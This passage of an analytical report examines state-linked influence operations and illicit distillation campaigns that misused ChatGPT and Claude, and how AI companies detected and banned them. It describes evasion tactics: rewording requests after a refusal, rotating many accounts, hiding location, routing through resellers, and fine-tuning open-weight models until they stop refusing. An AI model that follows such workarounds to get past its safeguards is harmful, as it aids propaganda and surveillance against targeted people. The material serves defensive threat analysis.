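The rating's weak point is that the operators habitually claim other people's work. Outside sources confirm the school event in Peru, the Polish coverage and the politician's reaction, but the claim that a forged email caused the event comes from the operators. They might have read about the odd event and added it to their record.

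They probably did not do this every time, though. Schools in Lima have little reason to honour Bandera, and Ecuadorian schools seem to have even less reason to swear loyalty to an American military contractor. OpenAI has better evidence when ChatGPT drafted a forgery that later appeared in public, because the draft shows that the operators had it first. The small share of content that passed through the model is therefore especially useful for checking the rest.

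The campaign does not reach Category 6, the level for concrete consequences. The school events were part of the deception, not a public reaction to it, and nothing published shows that anyone adopted the entry ban. Category 5 seems about right if the operators caused at least some of the incidents, although the category does not measure how many people believed the stories. Much of the evidence of reach consists of fact-checks and official denials, which expose more people to a false claim even as they correct it.

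### Seven invented journalists

The operators of the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and then to draft emails offering them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. The pace increased after war broke out between the two countries in 2026.

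One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that Instagram's transparency page listed his account as based in Iran, and that X showed he connected through an Android app for West Asia. An editor could have checked this in a few minutes, but small outlets that depend on freelancers may not have thought to.

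OpenAI did not name the outlets, but American reporters identified two. One was Middle East Monitor, a British website that ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later removed those authors' pages, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, a Romanian story that draws on NBC News. Middle East Monitor did not answer NPR's request for comment. The other was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos told NPR that this section is separate from its staff reporting, and a notice on the site says staff do not review community posts before publication. Publication there is therefore weaker evidence of a breakthrough than acceptance by Middle East Monitor.

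The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments typically drew views, likes and replies in single or double digits, and many of the reactions came from the operation's own accounts. In internal reports, the operators used a misleading calculation that made the comments look more successful. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

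The link to the Iranian state is weak. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with a commercial company running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the company or a client. A state body may have paid for the articles, since they were about a war Iran was fighting, but a business owner or political group could also have done so.

### A think tank made of copied articles

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed a cheaper front, the International Burke Institute (IBI), which called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, whose users wrote posts promoting the IBI on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian speakers.

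OpenAI's models did not produce the institute's website. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. For example, the site credited a paper on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. Some other material read like a machine translation from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

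The site also published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia, along with hostile reports on France, Germany, the European Union and the United States. Its list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* independently reports that the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

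OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. One operator had made logos for a dozen such channels. The "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

Unlike the SRC, which paid people to do its research, the Burke Institute copied its research. Online traces suggest that a handful of real people in Israel still represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia, so they may have been partners, employees or dupes. Its report includes no response from them or from the institute.

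### The operation linked to UAE officials

Anthropic found a more ambitious set of fronts on Claude. The case it calls GTG-84002 involved a single account, whose user had built a persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform that called Claude. A standing file gave it the same mission in hundreds of sessions: to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bans. The work had five parts:

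- running about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts on social media;
- setting up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state;
- ghost-writing testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the United Nations Human Rights Council;
- compiling files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists;
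- compiling dossiers against UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

The testimony was meant to sound like it came from independent Sudanese witnesses. The user used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. Diplomats who learned they had been deceived would have reason to doubt later Sudanese witnesses, including genuine ones.

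Anthropic is inconsistent about whether anyone gave the speeches. In its summary of trends, it refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious wording is safer because it comes from the detailed account and matches Anthropic's Category 3 rating. Anthropic said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. The Council broadcasts its sessions, so readers could check whether the speeches were given if Anthropic had published the two speakers' names.

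Anthropic has high confidence in the link to UAE government officials. The file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and the user funded the network of social media accounts. The names alone would be weak evidence, because a consultant hoping for a contract might address documents to officials who never asked for them. Such a consultant would be less likely to also pay for hundreds of accounts, although Anthropic does not say where the money came from. Its report contains no reply from the UAE government.

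On 4 June 2026, accounts in the network posted near-identical graphics on X under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking the Sudanese branch of the Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. An internal document described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". This is good evidence of the deception needed to show a breach of Anthropic's rules, which allow a government to campaign openly against the Brotherhood.

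### A radio station in Bangui

The other case involving Claude, GTG-04001, used the most conventional form of distribution, radio. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo (98.9 FM). According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics that looked like the work of local journalists.

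Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote a three-strike dismissal procedure and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored employees' articles and asked Claude which people to keep. When Claude objected that the scoring gave weight to politics, the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and continued. Unlike the researchers in Latin America, these employees almost certainly knew about the Russian connection, because their contracts mentioned it.

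The user went beyond propaganda, keeping updated records on opposition politicians and forging gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to anonymous sources. The refusal probably mattered, because an accusation without a name is much less likely to get a particular person arrested.

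Anthropic had help finding this operation. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices that the investigators obtained, from April and May, for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at a little over €20 each. The billing address was a building in Madrid with tourist apartments. Two email addresses led the investigators to Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. Media linked to the network had smeared the former French embassy employee in Bangui whose name was on one of the invoices.

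The investigators gave the information to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI connected it to a cluster of accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. The users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and done open-source research. Anthropic confirmed receipt and said it was investigating, but had told the investigators nothing more by the time they published in July. In September, Anthropic said their tip had prompted its review and confirmed who was involved. It linked the user to Politology and said the Russian state directed the operation, but did not give a level of confidence.

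All Eyes on Wagner notes that summaries and translations would not normally trigger a safeguard. That explains why OpenAI might miss such accounts, but it is a weaker excuse for Anthropic, because forged military documents and contracts demanding loyalty to Russia are unusual requests even in isolation. The user was able to continue making these requests until someone outside the company found a receipt.

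### Content, distribution and reach

In 2024 OpenAI's Ben Nimmo argued that AI let influence operators generate more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem, which was finding a credible way to put that material in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). The ratings since then mostly support him. The table adds three other operations that Anthropic found on Claude: a set of political tweets in Kenya, the French advertising agency's network of false news sites, and a campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group.

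| Operation | Main route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Fake accounts on one platform | 1 |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Social media comments | 2 |
| French agency's network | Invented news sites and fake accounts | 2 |
| MEK-linked campaign | The group's own broadcasters and social media | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Website, social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
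| GTG-84002 (UAE) | About 300 inauthentic accounts | 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | About a dozen existing outlets | 4 |
| GTG-04001 (Bangui) | Radio and local news outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Deceived schools, news media and forged leaks | 5 |

Based on the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, OpenAI likewise concludes that those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach when state media distributed the material.

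The scale partly explains this pattern, because it scores a campaign that plants articles in the press higher than one that posts comments, even if few people read the articles. In "Bogus Bylines", for example, one outlet that published the invented journalists had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, but the campaign's articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media, 24 Chasa reported.

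The radio case raises a similar difficulty because Radio Lengo Songo was already part of the Russian network. A broadcast there is closer to an operator posting on its own page than to a story spreading beyond the network. The MEK-linked campaign also had television and radio, but Anthropic gave it only Category 2 because the group owned the outlets. The higher rating for Bangui is reasonable if it is based on the local news outlets that carried the material. The operation had also arranged to get its content onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Anthropic gives no audience figures for any of these outlets.

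"Bogus Bylines" still offers the best comparison, since the same people used the same model to write comments and articles on the same subject. The comments got almost no attention, while editors accepted at least some of the articles. Distribution explains most of the difference. But AI helped with distribution too, because an editor is more likely to accept an article in fluent English. Linvill told NPR that AI made the Iranian operators' language feel authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

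AI can also make it cheaper to produce content for existing outlets, and for a state with its own broadcaster, lower staff costs may be the main benefit. Harouna Drabo, a journalist who studies information warfare, told All Eyes on Wagner that AI allows Russia's network in Africa to produce content on an industrial scale and cuts staff costs. Anthropic saw something similar in four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media. Their output went through established outlets such as Sputnik and RT, but the confirmed results ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that RT's newsroom put on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

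### Catching operations before launch

Anthropic says it may catch an operation while its organisers are still assembling it, because they use its models to produce their content. This is true in principle, since an AI company can watch an operator write the first article for a fake news site before a social network can see the site, which happens only when somebody shares a link.

The published dates give limited support to Anthropic's claim that it disrupted some operations early, including the French agency's network. The agency registered its domains in mid-2025, and on 11 September its sites published near-identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had been publishing for at least eleven weeks before the ban, though it had not built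 much of an audience.

Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul that was selling access to it. The platform's false news site dated only from May 2026, and its YouTube channel had one video. The company had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. But the platform already managed about a thousand fake accounts.

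The five main operations in this section were all operating publicly before the companies stopped them. The Burke Institute's website dates from February 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's report. "Bogus Bylines" had been placing articles for over a year. Radio Lengo Songo was broadcasting daily, the UAE-linked accounts were posting, and the SRC had staff and a list of publications. OpenAI saw the activity of "Dark Clark" especially late because it saw status reports, which usually describe work already done.

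Early detection is likely to work best against the operations that depend most on a model. A new network of false news sites needs thousands of articles, and an AI company can see them all if its model writes them. When employees write the articles, or when the operation consists of an email to a school, the company may see nothing until somebody asks its model to help summarize the work for a boss. The operations with the best chance of reaching people are therefore often those an AI company is least likely to catch in time.

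### What remained after the bans

The ban took away the "Dark Clark" operators' tool for writing reports and some help with forgeries, but they kept their email tricks and any access they had to local media. Publication probably hurt the operators more than the ban, because the SRC's researchers can now learn who was paying them, and a front that relies on honest employees is hard to keep going once they know.

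In the Iranian case, the ban stopped the operators from using the chatbot to edit articles and write pitch letters, and exposure made their seven false names useless with any editor who searches for them. The X and Instagram accounts of "Ervin B. Hoskins" appear to be suspended. But the operators still know which outlets accept articles from strangers, and they can quickly invent new names.

The Burke Institute lost its supply of promotional posts, but the week after OpenAI's disclosure, the Council on Foreign Relations still described the institute's website as featuring its research papers, index and list of supposed experts. OpenAI had no control over the website or the Telegram channels.

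Banning GTG-84002 removed the model behind the "Deadshot" persona, but the persona ran on the user's own platform, so its instructions could probably work with another company's model after some adjustment. The social media accounts and the false human rights group could exist without Claude, so Anthropic shared indicators with other companies. The station in Bangui still had its transmitter and journalists. Its coordinator lost accounts at two AI companies within a few months, which may have slowed the daily output, but Russian operators had run the station for years before either chatbot was available.

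The companies' accounts of these five cases end with the bans, so older operations are a better guide to what happens next. After a ban, at least some operators open another account or try another model. OpenAI exposed "Stop News", the apparently commercial Russian campaign, in 2024, but it was using ChatGPT again in 2025 and had shifted towards short videos. In June 2025 OpenAI also reported "recidivist" activity by an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. The Kenyan tweets came to light after OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service and Anthropic found the related operation on Claude.

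## Opponents who can open many accounts

Banning an operator does little if they can open another account the same day and the company doesn't recognise them. Several influence operators with modest resources have returned this way. Chinese AI companies have done the same with thousands of accounts at a time, and Anthropic's figures on them are the best public evidence of what a large organisation can do.

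### Operators who came back

"Stop News", the Russian operation that was using ChatGPT again in 2025, still wrote for the same false news outlets. By October 2025, OpenAI had noticed that the operators, once heavy users of AI images, now made few. VIGINUM, the French agency, dated this drop to the publication of reports by OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also noticed that the operators had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video generators. So they had adapted to exposure but kept their old brand names, which must have made them easier to recognise. OpenAI does not say how long they had been back before it banned them again.

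In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no sign that the party or any state was involved. The operator used a program to request the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account. Someone with no known backing could therefore use up an account every few batches. But a fixed format is easy to search for. Anthropic expects the operator to try again, so it has built detection around the operation's behaviour.

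Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders. The operator used one Claude account to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, and it does not say whether the operator started using Claude before or after losing access to ChatGPT.

The fastest documented return after a ban involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Some users had ties to military institutions, though Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing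 the platform through new subscriptions under new identities.

Nobody can work out from these cases how often banned operators return, because the companies can only describe the ones they caught twice.

### Twenty accounts

An illustrative example shows why linking accounts matters more than the number of bans. Suppose an operation has 20 accounts, and each has a 10% chance of detection in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the company detects at least one of them in a month is

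1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or 88%. On average, it detects two.

Using many accounts hurts the operator if investigators can trace the others from the first one they find. The operation will then probably lose all its accounts in the first month, whereas a single account would last ten months on average. If investigators can't trace the others, the operation loses two accounts a month and replaces them, which is cheap for anyone with a budget and hardly interrupts the work.

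Most real cases probably fall in between. If each detection has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the whole network, the monthly chance of losing every account is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If that one-in-ten chance is instead one in two, the monthly chance rises to 64%. A company can therefore gain a great deal by getting better at linking accounts, even if it detects no more of them individually.

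The example leaves out the fact that an account doing a twentieth of the work attracts less attention. If each account's monthly risk of detection fell in proportion, to 0.5%, the company would detect at least one of the 20 in about 10% of months, the same as if one account did all the work. Linking the detected account to all the others would then only cancel the benefit of spreading the work across accounts, and missing any of them would leave the operator better off.

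### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission "illicit distillation". It accused Chinese companies of this three times in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September threat report covered seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five.

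| Published in 2026 | Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Not given separately |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | Hundreds |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Not given separately |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
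| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Subtracting June's 28.8 million from September's 151 million leaves about 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of about 640,000 a day up to that date. Daily traffic seems to have more than tripled after Anthropic identified the campaign, although some of the increase may be earlier traffic that Anthropic recognised only later.

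Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba-linked operators were using, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic could link the accounts within the first pool but had not yet cut off the second. It does not say when it imposed the ban, how long the second pool lasted, or how these pools relate to the almost 25,000 accounts in its June letter.

Anthropic detected the earlier campaigns through patterns such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a harmless-looking request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic used technical records to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's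 published product plans. Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors.

Anthropic also has high confidence in the September attributions, but it says less about how it reached them. It does not explain how it identified Alibaba, though it describes the operators using Claude to help build Alibaba's internal systems for developing models, and such work could easily reveal their employer.

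The number of accounts is a poor guide to how conspicuous each one was. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, somewhat more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which is around 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. But Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is fewer than many ordinary people send.

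### What the accused companies replied

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusation. In September Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

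After the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of distillation. Tian is right that the technique is common, but opening accounts under false identities would break Anthropic's rules however the chatbot's answers were used.

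US officials went further than Anthropic in their accusations. In a joint advisory on distillation published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of copying from several American developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry, responding to US officials rather than to Anthropic, said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

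The advisory adds weight to Anthropic's account, but it is unclear how much, because Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same records. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in February in a memo to a congressional committee, which Yusuf Mahmood cited in his testimony to that committee.

### What a security service would need

Companies with commercial aims ran the distillation campaigns. Even if the Chinese government knew about them, it did not necessarily direct them. The campaigns show what is possible with enough money and staff, but they are not evidence that any security service has done the same. The state-linked operations in Anthropic's report were far smaller. The two Iranian units that shared the "Arman" case system had 16 accounts between them.

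A security service would not need thousands of accounts, either. Copying a model takes millions of exchanges, and that volume helps investigators detect the campaign. An office that writes a few thousand dossiers a month could do so from a handful of accounts, so investigators would have to notice what it was writing. The content could be easier to recognize, because official templates and lists of dissidents are more revealing than coding exercises. But an office that learned to leave out revealing details, and could afford to replace a few accounts a month, might be harder to stop than Alibaba.

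Some users had security work done by Claude without opening an account. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of their own models. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force asked DeepSeek to work on a tool that compared people's movements with police records.

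These users presumably believed they were using Chinese models. Anthropic could close the accounts that relayed their requests, but the users had no Claude accounts themselves, and Moonshot and DeepSeek could use their own models to keep serving them. An agency that runs a model on its own computers doesn't need a provider.

SenseTime's training data included other people's conversations with Claude, which the company had bought from data vendors. Closing every account SenseTime held would not have stopped those purchases.

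### Identity checks

Anthropic now tries to trace a suspicious network to the organisation behind it instead of banning accounts one by one. In the 20-account example, this raises the chance that detecting one account exposes the rest. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, because opening two new ones a month would require a real person willing to show documents for each.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs that they are reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The three American agencies also recommend stronger verification, along with closer monitoring of single subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a whole business, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

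There is little public evidence of how well the checks work. Anthropic announced stricter verification for some kinds of account in February, and the largest campaign it has measured came afterwards. The changes did not prevent that campaign, although it might have been larger without them. Anthropic has not published how many users it has asked to verify their identity, how many failed, or how many of those came back. The checks probably work better against freelancers than against states, since governments issue identity documents.

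### Regional and ownership restrictions

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Without the restriction on subsidiaries, a Chinese company could sign up through an office abroad.

These restrictions are a weak barrier. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also blocks access from Iran, yet it found three accounts whose users were planning propaganda for Iranian state institutions, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of a government ministry. The users hid their location but repeatedly named their employers in their conversations.

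The restrictions are more useful as grounds for a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of two researchers who were working on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes. The work had plausible medical uses, and Anthropic's automatic safeguards had let most of it through, but the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions, which was enough to ban them.

A drawback of the restrictions is that they push users towards resellers, who mix many customers' requests together. Anthropic found one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at once, with distillation traffic hidden among unrelated requests. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic can ban every account in such a network for breaking its access rules, but it needs other evidence to establish which organisation sent each request.

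### Sharing between companies

When an operator spreads work across several AI companies, each company sees only part of the evidence. Zhipu, for example, sent hacking puzzles to another American company's model and had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, Music Business Worldwide reported, citing Bloomberg. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies want cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models to take part too.

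Anthropic believes that American antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to share information, and in its June letter it asked Congress to help. The concern is understandable, since antitrust authorities investigate agreements between rivals about whom to exclude. Some cooperation still happens, as the Kenyan case shows.

That case is the clearest success for sharing, but it involved one person whose tweets never spread beyond a single platform. Sharing did much less against the life-science platform, whose operator returned within days even though Anthropic had passed its findings to other AI companies and governments. No company has published how many accounts it has closed because of another company's tip.

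Political pressure hasn't visibly deterred the distillers either. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plan to counter them would frighten China's AI labs. The June letter supported his doubt, because the Alibaba campaign it described continued after the Trump administration raised the issue.

### Making the answers less useful

The best evidence of an opponent giving up comes from a different kind of countermeasure. Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards spoiled the results and the researchers eventually stopped. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

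Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for training by having the model summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. The agencies suggest that developers also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. Neither measure would work well against surveillance. A dossier on a dissident is just as useful to the police without the model's reasoning, and a deliberately false answer could lead them to target the wrong person.

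## Models that governments run themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor accounts because ChatGPT and Claude run on computers the companies control. When a government office runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer has no logs to read or account to close. The model's licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer would learn of a breach only if somebody reported it, and it could not take the model files back.

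The developer also loses control over how the model behaves. Models refuse requests because of their training, so anyone with the files and some skill can train one further until it stops refusing. The download also doesn't include any filters the developer runs on its own hosted service.

An operation still leaves traces wherever it meets the outside world. Fake accounts need phone numbers and internet addresses, which social platforms can compare. Phishing pages need web domains. Many government offices publish what they buy, and employees sometimes leak information. The text itself is a poor clue. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the modified models that developers created on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Even if an investigator could tell that Qwen wrote a post, that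 would narrow the search very little. Surveillance leaves fewer traces than propaganda because its dossiers can stay inside a police network.

### The GoLaxy documents

A leak gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of a Chinese company that builds such systems. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, a former government technologist, received a link to PDFs in Chinese from a colleague in April 2025, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The 399 pages appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company founded by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson published their findings that August, and Vanderbilt has put the archive online (Goldstein and Benson, *The GoLaxy Documents*). The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leaker seemed to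 be an employee angry about pay and working conditions.

The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", which the company calls GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which relays an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, divides it into four functions. The system follows political events across platforms, picks out people worth targeting, writes text in different styles for different audiences, and posts it through hundreds of automated accounts. GoLaxy said it had sifted 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong to find about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. Its database on Taiwan held files on 170 politicians, along with about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident. The company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and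 former members of the US Congress.

One page lists GoLaxy's clients, including China's internet regulator, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The New York Times also names the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, as a client, and quotes former US officials who said American intelligence had confirmed the company's work for Chinese security agencies. Their anonymous accounts are the only support for the client list that doesn't come from GoLaxy.

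It is much less clear which models GoLaxy used. The Record wrote that the fake personas ran on DeepSeek, but most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released its best-known open-weight model, R1, in January 2025. The New York Times attributes the DeepSeek connection to GoLaxy's website, which said the company's public-facing platform had begun using DeepSeek. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) also cites GoLaxy's claim that DeepSeek had improved the company's monitoring of public opinion. So there is reasonable evidence that GoLaxy has put an open-weight model into a monitoring product, but only thin evidence that DeepSeek has written posts for its personas.

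GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and was independent of the government. After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to national security work from its website. The removals don't prove what that work was, but they cast some doubt on its denials.

A second dispute is over how much of GoPro was real. Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational" in a guest essay for the newspaper, but its reporters wrote that it was unclear from the documents whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. The reporters' caution seems right, because some of the pages are pitch materials, apparently for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One campaign they describe used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic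 policy, which public opposition forced the government to drop anyway.

Later research suggests that the system was less finished, and the industry around it larger, than they first appeared. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Part of the evidence was that GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear in the leak, had followed or befriended two of them. Running the model in-house did not protect the company from that mistake. The company also admits in the documents that it struggled to build convincing fake accounts in large numbers without platforms noticing, which was apparently harder than writing the posts.

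Ohlberg used procurement records and company websites as well as the leak. She found that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and that human operators do much of the work with software that assigns them tasks. She describes GoLaxy as one firm among many. A 2016 directive made Chinese government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism, and police bureaus, courts, hospitals and universities now buy monitoring services from competing vendors. Even small cities with little international exposure want to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. An American company that bans one vendor's staff therefore removes very little of the supply. Procurement records help investigators follow this market, but military and intelligence units seldom publish theirs.

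### Domestic models in censorship and policing

Inside China, the state doesn't need to hide its use of AI from the developer. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes Chinese authorities using language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it forms. StratNews Global's summary of the findings lists predictive policing, biometric surveillance networks, and AI in courts and prisons. Many of those systems probably aren't language models, since recognising faces is a different task from reading text.

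ASPI's researchers also used 200 images to test how Chinese models handle politically sensitive pictures. An Alibaba model described a photograph of a protest against abuses in Xinjiang as "individuals in a public setting holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). That description misleads an ordinary user, but a censor could use it as a label when sorting thousands of pictures.

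Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, judged it very likely that China's military and defence industry had built intelligence tools on a mix of foreign and Chinese models, including ones from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

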